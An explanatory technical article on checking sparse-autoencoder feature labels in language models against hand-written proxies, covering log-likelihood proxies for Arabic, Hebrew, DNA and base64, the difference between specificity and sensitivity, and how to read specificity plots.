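# Checking interpretability features against hand-written proxies: specificity, sensitivity and expected-value plots

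## What a feature is, and how its label can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes internally. Researchers split the network's internal state into small parts, look for the inputs that make each part active, and give the part a name, such as "Arabic script". Others rely on these names when they audit a model or try to change its behaviour, though a name is often based on ten or twenty examples. One way to test a name is to write a separate detector for the concept, called a proxy, and compare its output with the part's activity over a large body of text. This approach is based on a 2020 study of curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

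### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single bytes. A common English word is usually one token, while a single Arabic letter often takes two. For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation for that token. Bricken and colleagues studied a list of 512 neurons in a very small transformer (the standard design for language models) with only one layer.

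Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in the small transformer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image classifier responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works fairly well as long as few of the concepts occur at the same time.

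Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy calculation in which a neuron that responds to two kinds of input lowers the loss even without superposition. The model receives four kinds of input, A to D, which are equally common and never occur together, and each has its own correct next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but splits its probability equally among three tokens for the other inputs, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

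For this reason researchers look beyond single neurons to directions, that is, weighted combinations of many neurons. A feature is any such direction, or a single neuron, that a researcher treats as one unit and that may stand for a concept. A feature that responds to one concept only is monosemantic. The main tool for finding good directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large learned set. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

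$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + b'\big)_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of neuron activations for one token. The encoder first subtracts the learned offset vector $b$ from $x$. $W$ is a learned table of weights with one row for each feature. The vector $b'$ holds one learned number per feature, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The subscript $i$ selects the entry for feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation. For example, if the weighted sum for a token is 3.2 and the feature's entry in $b'$ is −1.5, the activation is 1.7. If the sum is 1.0, the activation is 0.

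The second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of $x$ from the activations. It multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, adds up the results and adds $b$ back. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt list and the total size of the feature activations. The size penalty drives most activations to zero on any given token. In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, 512 neurons yielded 4,096 features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used much the same method on other small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Eight months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a token.

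SAE training doesn't reward features for matching human concepts. SAEs that do best on sparsity and reconstruction routinely learn features that mix several concepts, according to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026). So SAE features need checking, just as neurons do, and the checking matters in practice. Anthropic used SAE features, among other tools, to investigate Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour in the alignment assessment for the model's 2026 system card. In the company's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe how researchers start from transcripts of worrying behaviour, pick out the active features that seem important, and use some of them to monitor other transcripts. If one of those features were mislabelled, the researchers would be monitoring for the wrong thing.

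### Labels from the top of the activation spectrum

Researchers usually label a feature by running a large amount of text through the model, sorting the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and naming whatever the top few have in common. Language models now do most of the naming, which people used to do, and they often have little evidence to work from. For example, the pipeline in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives the language model the ten sentences with the highest activations.

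Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest different labels in different datasets. They studied BERT, an older language model from Google. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were all about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events introduced by a date, and in novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

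In the same study, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. They agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences, and 82% of the sets from random directions, which nobody had any reason to think meaningful. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but they are enough to show that a clear theme among the top ten sentences is weak evidence that the feature stands for that theme.

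A label based on a feature's top examples can be wrong partly because those examples cover only a small part of the activation spectrum, the full range of a feature's activations from barely active to its maximum. Bricken and colleagues observe that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at the top of the spectrum but are mixed lower down. They counted this as a weakness of their own earlier work, so when they had an annotator score features and neurons for interpretability, they divided each spectrum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

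SAE features have the same problem, though often in a milder form. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that is active inside Python docstrings (the explanatory notes in program code) throughout the upper 70% of its range, but on all sorts of text unrelated to code in the lower 30%. This feature comes from a close relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. Some weak activations are more closely related to a feature's label. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responds mostly to apostrophes, and where it is only weakly active, the tokens tend to be other punctuation. The single neuron-like dimension that best represented apostrophes in the same model responded to different things at different strengths.

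Some labels are wrong about the concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested published features of the open model Llama 3.1. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on the word "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". When they suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, whose label mentions exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was strongly active on text about a photographer's choice of exposure. Ronge et al. point out that the feature may combine several concepts in such cases, or the language model that wrote the label may have poorly described a feature that makes sense.

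A feature can also stay inactive on text that fits its label, and active examples cannot reveal this error, however evenly they are drawn from the spectrum. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give the example of a feature for harmful requests. Reading the texts that activate it may confirm that they are all harmful requests, but it cannot show how many other harmful requests leave the feature inactive. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured such misses in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The test used features whose labels described the content of the text and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In a late layer, these features missed 7.3% of English rewordings of the sentence and 30.1% of Serbian versions, though nothing in the labels indicated this.

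### Two questions and the table behind them

Before accepting a label, a researcher has to check the feature's specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the share of the feature's active cases in which the concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's cases in which the feature is active. Both are calculated from the four counts in a two-by-two table, which sorts cases by whether the feature is active and whether the concept is present.

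The Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues, for example, responds to Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and perhaps other languages in that script. Their proxy scores each token by how much more probable it is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, which is its base rate, and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. At that base rate, a sample of 1,000,000 tokens contains 1,300 in Arabic script. If the feature is active on 1,000 tokens, 810 of those are in Arabic script, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

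| | Arabic script present | Arabic script absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 810 | 190 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 490 (false negatives) | 998,510 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only the two percentages are real measurements. The sample size is a round number chosen for convenience, and the count of 1,000 active tokens is invented, so the 190 false positives and 490 false negatives are also illustrative. Specificity is 810/1,000, or 81%, which is the measured figure. Sensitivity is 810/1,300, or about 62%, but this isn't a finding about the feature because it depends on the invented count. Even a carefully measured specificity leaves sensitivity almost completely undetermined. At the same specificity, sensitivity would be 31% if the feature were active on 500 tokens and 93% if it were active on 1,500.

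Interpretability researchers usually use "specificity" to mean what statisticians call precision, and "sensitivity" to mean recall. In medical testing, specificity is the share of cases without the condition in which the test is negative. By that definition, the specificity in the table would be 998,510 out of 998,700, or 99.98%, which is high mainly because Arabic script is so rare.

A small example from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, shows why neither share is enough alone. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active on the two dogs and the cat. The right label is "pet". The label "animal" still gets a perfect specificity, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its sensitivity is only one half. With the label "dog" it is the other way round: the neuron is active on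 every dog, yet only two of its three active cases are dogs. A label that is too broad survives any check of specificity, and a label that is too narrow survives any check of sensitivity. Oikarinen and colleagues note that perhaps the most common check of all, in which raters look at the top examples and judge whether the label fits, measures only how often the concept is present when the unit is highly active. (They call this quantity "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so their "precision" and "recall" are swapped relative to the usage above.)

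The table also groups all activations above zero together. The 81% is an average across activation levels, ranging from 25% Arabic where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5.

### The five claims

Specificity and sensitivity concern only the inputs that activate a feature. Bricken and colleagues wanted to show more than that, and for each feature they studied in detail they tried to establish five claims:

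1. When the feature is active, the concept is usually present (specificity).
2. When the concept is present, the feature is usually active (sensitivity).
3. The feature has a downstream effect on the model's output that fits the label.
4. The feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. A similar feature appears when researchers train an SAE on a different model.

They put most weight on specificity, because a polysemantic unit typically responds to plainly unrelated things, and a feature that is active only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in that way. An SAE learns from activations alone, so a feature could also reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. The claim about downstream effects addresses this possibility. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, which is hard to explain if the model ignores the feature.

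The claim about neurons addresses the possibility that the SAE only reproduced a neuron that already responded to one thing. For Arabic script, the neuron whose activity most resembled the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture. The feature also recurred in a second transformer with the same design and training data but a different random starting point, where the matching feature's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. That is good evidence that the feature is not an accident of one training run, but two such similar models provide little evidence about larger or differently trained ones.

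Some of the claims a label makes can be true while others are false. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the top examples of one feature suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for sentences in which a chatbot denies having feelings. Adding the feature to the model's activations at high strength produced contemplative prose instead. Later work has not always tried to establish every claim either. Templeton and colleagues set out to establish just two for their example features, specificity and influence on behaviour.

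Bricken and colleagues used proxies to test the claims about specificity, sensitivity and downstream effects, which limited the features they could examine this closely. They picked Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) because a short program can recognise each from its characters. They remark that text about fantasy games would have been much harder to recognise this way.

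## Hand-written proxies: turning a concept into a computable test

A detector takes a piece of text (or an image, or a game position) and returns a yes or no, or a score. It counts as a proxy only if the researcher builds it without looking at the feature. The idea for the label usually comes from the feature, as when somebody reads the top examples and sees Arabic, but the rule for detecting Arabic has to come from another source. Bricken and colleagues took theirs from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, because its list of Arabic characters does not depend on their feature.

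The independence matters because agreement is evidence only if the rule and the feature could have disagreed. Suppose a researcher writes a rule for DNA sequences, notices that the feature is also active on some strings the rule misses, widens the rule to include them, and reports the agreement on the same text. The agreement was bound to improve, because the researcher copied part of the feature's activity into the rule. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. A manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so the researchers split the neurons by how active they were beforehand, and the quiet ones then seem to become more active in response. Many of them were probably quiet by chance in the first measurement and would have become more active anyway. A researcher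 who has widened a rule can still use it, but has to measure the agreement again on new text.

### The log-likelihood ratio

For each concept, Bricken and colleagues score a string $s$ by its log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the string's probability in text that fits the concept, and the denominator is its probability in the data as a whole. The score is zero if the two are equal and 6.9 if the numerator is a thousand times larger. All logarithms here are natural.

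Bricken and colleagues chose logarithms because they expected training to make a feature's activation follow a log-likelihood. The model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so adding a fixed amount to a score multiplies that token's odds by a fixed factor. In a one-layer model, a feature adds its activation times a fixed weight to each score, apart from a rescaling step, so doubling the activation doubles the feature's effect on the log-odds. They offer this as an intuition, and it is weaker for deeper models, where later layers process a feature's contribution before it reaches the output.

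The denominator is the same for base64 and DNA. It is the product of the frequencies of the string's tokens:

$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of all tokens in the data that are $t$. The formula treats tokens as independent, so it understates the probability of strings whose tokens often occur together, such as "New York", which makes their scores too high. This rarely matters, because the numerator for ordinary text is usually tiny.

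For base64, the numerator is the probability of getting the string by picking characters at random from the 64 that the encoding uses (upper-case and lower-case letters, digits, "+" and "/"). Each of these has probability 1/64, and any other character has probability $10^{-10}$. A probability of zero would send the score to minus infinity at the first stray character, whereas $10^{-10}$ subtracts about 23. The numerator is a product over characters and the denominator a product over tokens, so each token adds its own amount to the score:

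$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{c \in s} \log P(c) - \sum_{t \in s} \log p(t)$$

A token of $n$ base64 characters therefore raises the score only if its frequency is below $1/64^n$. The token "fr", which is also an abbreviation for French, raises the score if it makes up less than one in 4,096 tokens. A common ten-letter English word would have to be rarer than one in $10^{18}$ to raise the score, so words lower it even without a space or punctuation mark to distinguish them from base64.

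The DNA proxy works the same way with a smaller alphabet of A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Bricken and colleagues also found the approach useful for hexadecimal and binary strings, though they did not use those proxies in the paper.

For Arabic and Hebrew they start from the other end. Nobody can easily write down how probable a given sentence is among all Arabic texts, but a program can easily check whether a string consists of Arabic characters. Bayes' rule turns the second quantity into the first:

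$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\, P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Dividing by $P(s)$ to get the ratio cancels it, and token frequencies drop out of the score altogether:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

$P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ is 1 if every character lies in one of the blocks (ranges of character numbers) that Unicode associates with Arabic, and $10^{-10}$ if any character lies outside them. $P(\text{Arabic})$ comes from running the same check on a random sample of the data. If $P(\text{Arabic})$ equals the 0.13% base rate, an all-Arabic string scores 6.6 and a string with any character outside the blocks scores −16.4.

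Tokens that are only part of a character need another method. For example, the model receives the letter ث as two single-byte tokens, and neither is a character a program could look up. Bricken and colleagues sampled random occurrences of such tokens and took the fraction that occurred in Arabic script as $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$.

### From strings to tokens

A feature has an activation on every token, so the proxy needs a score for every token too. The activation may partly depend on what came before: an Arabic feature could become more active towards the end of a long Arabic passage. For this reason the researchers score every string that ends at the token, whatever its starting point, and keep the highest score:

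$$\text{score}(t_i) = \max_{j \le i}\ \log \frac{P(t_j \ldots t_i \mid \text{concept})}{P(t_j \ldots t_i)}$$

For DNA and base64, each further token of the right kind usually adds to the score, so the maximum selects the whole unbroken run and leaves out the English text before it. The maximum helps less with Arabic, because a long Arabic string scores the same 6.6 as a single letter. The score therefore cannot reflect a feature that strengthens along an Arabic passage, although the researchers used such a feature as their example of why to take the maximum. The maximum does help with split characters, since the second byte of ث may be ambiguous alone, but with the first it forms a complete Arabic letter and gets the full score.

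For DNA, the string must contain at least two tokens. A single token such as "CAT" consists entirely of DNA letters and has probability $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$ under the random model. In ordinary text, such a token makes up far less than one in 64 tokens, so it would always get a positive score, even where "CAT" means the animal.

The last choice is the threshold between "present" and "absent". Bricken and colleagues threshold the Arabic score at zero when they compare it with the feature, and for DNA they keep only the sign of the score. Zero is lenient because the probability that a string belongs to the concept is the base rate times the likelihood ratio, so at a score of zero it is no higher than the base rate. An Arabic score has to reach about 6.0 before the string is more likely to be Arabic than not. The leniency seldom matters in practice, because a complete character scores 6.6 if it is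 Arabic and −16.4 if it is not, and the DNA scores also fell into two clearly separate groups. It can matter for single bytes, because a byte scores 2.0 and passes even if only 1% of its occurrences are in Arabic text.

### Scoring a short DNA string

The string TGGAGT, for example, is split into the tokens "TGG" and "AGT". Suppose that "TGG" makes up one in a million tokens and "AGT" one in 100,000 (both frequencies are invented). Then $P(s)$ is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-11}$. The string has six letters, so $P(s \mid \text{DNA})$ is $(1/4)^6$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. The ratio is about 24 million and its logarithm is 17.0, far above zero.

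The table adds three more cases, assuming that "CAT" and " AGT" (with a leading space) also make up one in 100,000 tokens each, and that a character outside the DNA alphabet has the same probability of $10^{-10}$ as in the base64 proxy. Vertical bars in the first column separate tokens.

| String | P(s given DNA) | P(s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGG&#124;AGT | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ | 17.0 |
| TGG&#124; AGT | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ | −6.0 |
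| TGG&#124;AGT&#124; AGT | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.3 |
| CAT (one token, so not allowed) | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 |

A single space takes the score from 17.0 to −6.0, though a biologist would read both strings as the same sequence. Bricken and colleagues found that the proxy missed the triplets "TGG AGT" for this reason, even though the feature was active on them. In the third row, a run of six DNA letters before the space is just long enough to outweigh the penalty at these frequencies. A sequence with a space after every triplet never has such a run, so its score falls further with each triplet.

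### Errors built into the rules

In the Arabic and Hebrew proxies, one foreign character outweighs a run of letters of any length. A comma in the middle of an Arabic sentence scores −16.4, because every string that ends at the comma contains it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) explains that commas, quotation marks and the digits 1, 2, 3 belong to no one script, and warns that using block names as a simple substitute for scripts generally gives poor results. Some of the Hebrew feature's strong activations fall on tokens that fail the proxy, and a significant part of these are spaces and punctuation marks. A table of counts therefore lists these spaces and marks as false positives, although the text around them may well be Hebrew.

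A better rule would use script runs, the stretches of text that font-selection software treats as belonging to one script. Characters shared between scripts can join the run around them, so a proxy built on runs would count the comma in an Arabic sentence as Arabic. Whether that is right depends on the label. "Arabic script" could mean Arabic letters or text written in Arabic, and these two meanings classify every space differently. The researcher should choose between them before looking at where the feature is active.

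The DNA proxy is also too narrow. It misses sequences with punctuation or missing bases, as well as the characters '- in the string 5'-TCT, a common way of writing the start of a sequence. The feature is active on those characters, which makes sense because DNA comes next. When Bricken and colleagues read a random sample of tokens on which the feature and proxy disagreed, the feature indicated DNA in all but two cases. They left the rule as it was and reported the disagreements. This avoids the circularity described above, but readers have to allow for the proxy's errors when interpreting the numbers.

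The base64 proxy misses some real base64 and gives high scores to some strings that aren't base64. Real base64 often ends in one or two "=" signs, and some formats also break the encoded data into lines. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the standard, requires the "=" padding unless another specification makes an exception. The proxy's 64 characters include neither "=" nor the line break. Hexadecimal strings, however, use only digits and a few letters, all of which are also base64 characters, and they are rare enough in the data to get a high score. The model has a separate feature for hexadecimal, so the base64 feature seems to miss cases that it has no reason to cover. The proxy also treats base64 as more random than it is. Six spaces in a row, for example, become "ICAgICAg".

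A proxy that is too narrow counts some correct activations as false positives, which makes the feature look less specific than it is. One that is too broad adds false negatives, which makes the feature look less sensitive than it is. A broad proxy can also hide a real fault. If a base64 proxy also matches hexadecimal strings, a base64 feature that wrongly activates on those strings will produce no false positives. High specificity is therefore weaker evidence when the proxy is broad.

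### Four kinds of proxy

Character rules are the simplest proxies, but few concepts have their own alphabet. Researchers have used three other kinds of proxy, each with its own typical error.

| Kind | Example | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character rule | Hebrew letters | A few lines of code, for any amount of text | Shared characters; other strings in the same alphabet |
| Pattern rule | "then" after an earlier "If" | More code with every exception | Exceptions that nobody thought of |
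| Human labels | Curated notes on proteins | Expert time for every example | Missing labels; labels broader than the activations |
| Exact program state | A knight on f3 in chess | A program that computes the state | Properties missing from the researcher's list |

Pattern rules look for combinations of tokens, including repetition of earlier text. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted such rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. The rules describe features of its attention heads, the parts that carry information from one token to another. They have the same form as hand-written pattern rules, but they are not independent proxies because they come from the model itself. One feature in the first layer is active on "then" when "If" came earlier, and a single rule accounts for most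 of what they observed. Most features took around 100 rules to describe well, and the fit was generally worse in later layers.

Exceptions to a pattern are harder to capture. A feature that promotes the word "English" after a Canadian city and "speaks" may need another rule that suppresses it after "Montreal". Friedman and colleagues found such suppressing rules in over a fourth of the first-layer features. They note that these rules are hard to find by reading top examples, which show only what activates a feature. A researcher who writes the pattern by hand will probably leave them out too. Their test was fairly easy because it left out weak activations, and the rules only had to distinguish each feature's 100 strongest cases from 100 random cases where the feature was inactive.

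People can label concepts that no rule captures, as researchers did for images of curves in 2020, but an example that an expert left unlabelled may still contain the concept. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, measured how much this matters in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. They trained simple classifiers to detect helices, a common local shape, from the model's activations, then scored them against two sets of labels using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. F1 was 0.41 against SwissProt, a database in which curators annotate only the regions that experiments have characterised, and 0.85 against labels that a program computed for every position from the protein's structure.

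Most of the gap came from missing labels. Of the false positives against SwissProt, 90% were helices according to the computed labels, compared with 36% of unannotated positions overall. For strands, another local shape, the figures were 61% and 10%. These results concern trained classifiers, but incomplete labels also cause a feature's correct activations to be counted as false positives, and Jedryszek and colleagues treat scores against such labels as lower bounds.

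Curated labels can also be coarser than a feature. SwissProt annotations range from single sites to whole functional domains, and a feature may be active on only a few amino acids within a domain. A feature that is active on 3 of a domain's 200 amino acids has a sensitivity of 1.5% per amino acid, even if it activates in every such domain. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) deals with this by calculating precision per amino acid and recall per domain.

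Even careful annotators can disagree. In the study of Gemma 3 labels across languages, Karne recruited two native speakers for each of three languages, and each person judged whether 200 reworded sentences kept their meaning and read naturally. The speakers accepted 96.0% of the English rewordings unchanged but only 70.7% of the Serbian ones, and the two Serbian speakers also agreed with each other less than the two English speakers did.

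When a program can compute the exact state that a text describes, no annotator has to make judgments. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied language models trained only on lists of moves in chess or Othello. The text never shows the board, but a program can replay the moves to compute the position of every piece. A proxy is a function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1. For chess, they defined one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, 768 in all, and added proxies for strategic properties such as a pinned piece.

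These proxies make no mistakes about the board, but researchers have to choose them. Karvonen and colleagues selected the strategic properties from their knowledge of chess and from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero, and they acknowledge that their measures depend on researchers' preconceptions. A feature for a property that isn't on the list will match none of the proxies, even if the feature is clear. Small differences in definition also matter. One feature they found responds to a knight on f3 that belongs to the player whose turn it is. The proxy "white knight on f3" would agree with this feature on White's turns but miss the black knights it responds to on Black's turns.

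Outside games, researchers can get similar certainty by making the test data themselves. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a benchmark of collages made from separate objects, so whoever builds an image knows what is in it. Karne used a fixed conversion table to produce the Latin-script Serbian sentences from the Cyrillic ones. The two versions differ only in script, so wording cannot explain why features missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. But data made this way may not resemble the text or images that the model normally receives.

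### Semantic regexes

Programmers describe text patterns with regular expressions, a compact notation that a computer can match exactly. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to feature labels, using a language with three basic components. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word ("color", "colors", "coloring"), and a field matches anything in a category, so that `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". Labels can put components in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional, or restrict a match to a context such as politics. The label `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature active on times followed by "p.m.".

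A language model wrote each semantic regex from the feature's ten strongest examples, and the same model scored it. The regexes were about as accurate as labels in ordinary English on features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2, and they were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two English methods. Boggust and colleagues had each method label a feature five times, using different samples of its examples. The regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English labels.

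In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one that should narrowly fail to. They did as well or better with semantic regexes on 9 of 12 features. On the others, the short labels sometimes left out too much. For a feature that responds to days of the week inside full sentences, many participants typed only "Monday", which activated it slightly. Similarly, a reader of the label `[:field musician:]` would expect "guitarist" to activate the feature strongly, but the feature responds to names such as Taylor Swift.

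A semantic regex does not meet the definition of a proxy, though it looks like one. Its author has seen the feature's top examples, and a language model, not a program, decides whether a text matches it. A label made only of symbols comes closest to meeting the definition. A researcher could turn `[:symbol Advertisement:]` into an ordinary text search and count matches on fresh text, although the notation doesn't specify whether lowercase "advertisement" should count.

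### Which concepts a rule can capture

A hand-written rule needs a concept whose definition a program can apply, such as an alphabet, a fixed pattern of tokens or the rules of a game. The definition must also rarely match unrelated text by accident, as it can with "CAT" and hexadecimal strings. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked their four features from 4,096, so good results on those four don't show how often SAE features in general match their labels.

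The four features come from a model with a single layer, and rules can probably capture a smaller share of features in larger models. When Boggust and colleagues labelled 1,000 features in every layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2, labels with a single component were often enough in early layers, while later layers needed longer labels with more categories and contexts. Friedman and colleagues' rules also fit worse in later layers. A program can search for "p.m." in any amount of text, but to find every musician it would need a very long list of names or another model to identify them.

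## Specificity: is the concept present when the feature is active?

Once a proxy has scored every token, measuring specificity is mostly counting:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

TP is the number of true positives, where the feature is active and the concept is present, and FP is the number of false positives. In medicine, specificity is a different fraction. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives it as TN/(TN + FP). TN is the number of true negatives, where the feature is inactive and the concept is absent.

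Medical specificity divides by all the tokens without the concept, which for a rare concept are nearly the whole dataset. This is why it was 99.98% in the table for Arabic script, although only 81% of the active tokens were Arabic. With 1,900 false positives instead of 190, the 81% would fall to 30%, but the 99.98% would fall only to 99.81%. Even a unit active on 1,000 tokens picked at random would have a medical specificity of 99.9%, though only one or two of those tokens would be Arabic.

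Confusing the two fractions can lead to badly wrong conclusions. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) describes a neuron in an image classifier with the label "buffet". The neuron reached at least 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of the images that showed no buffet. The paper then treats this figure as an error rate for detections: when the neuron reaches that level, a buffet is present in all but about 12.4% of cases. That doesn't follow, because the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

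$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here $b$ is the base rate, $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the share of concept-free cases in which the unit is active. For the buffet neuron, $f$ is 0.124 and $s$ is at most 0.836, the share of buffet images on which the neuron was active at all. If 1% of images show a buffet, at least 94% of the detections are wrong. The paper's figure would be right only if more than half of all images showed a buffet.

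### Reading a specificity plot

A specificity plot is a histogram of a feature's nonzero activations. The horizontal axis shows activation strength, and the height of each bar shows how many tokens have an activation of that strength. The researcher colours each bar by its tokens' proxy scores. In Bricken and colleagues' plots for DNA and Hebrew, for example, blue marks tokens on which the proxy did not detect the concept, so the share of a bar that isn't blue is the specificity at that level of activation.

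The Arabic feature's specificity is 25% at the weakest activations, 98% above an activation of 5, and 81% overall. The table below splits up the 1,000 active tokens from the earlier example to show how these percentages can fit together. Only the three percentages were measured, and the counts are invented to match them.

| Activation | Active tokens | Arabic | Not Arabic | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
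| Barely active | 160 | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| In between | 340 | 280 | 60 | 82% |
| Above 5 | 500 | 490 | 10 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 810 | 190 | 81% |

The overall figure is an average that gives taller bars more weight, so it depends on the bars' heights as well as their colours. A display of example texts can hide those heights. If it shows ten examples from each level, a level with 1% of the activations takes up as much space as one with half of them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes that feature browsers print the share of activations beside each group of examples.

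Each bar is also easier to interpret when compared with the concept's base rate. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of all tokens, so a specificity of 25% at weak activation means that a token on which the feature is barely active is about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a token picked at random. If a concept occurred in a quarter of all text, the same 25% would mean that weak activation carries no information about it.

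A researcher can raise specificity by ignoring weak activations, but this lowers sensitivity. Counting only activations above 5 in the table gives a specificity of 98%, but the feature then detects 490 of the 1,300 Arabic tokens (38%) instead of 810 (62%). *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this point about a feature for code errors that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active on many things that aren't code errors, so an alarm based on it would go off too often, and raising the threshold would make the alarm miss some real errors.

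### Why weak activations are less specific

Low specificity at weak activation is common but not universal. When Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score features at different activation levels, many were consistent with their labels at every level. Others were consistent in the top 60% of the activation spectrum but quickly became harder to interpret below that. Researchers have suggested several explanations, and each predicts a different kind of false positive.

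Some false positives come from errors in the proxy. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a thesis that reprints the study, gives the example of a newline on which the Arabic feature was active. Its proxy score was low because the newline character lies outside the Arabic Unicode blocks. A reader can spot such cases from the surrounding text, and recounting with a better proxy removes them. They can occur at any level of activation. For example, the Hebrew feature's strong activations include some on spaces and punctuation marks.

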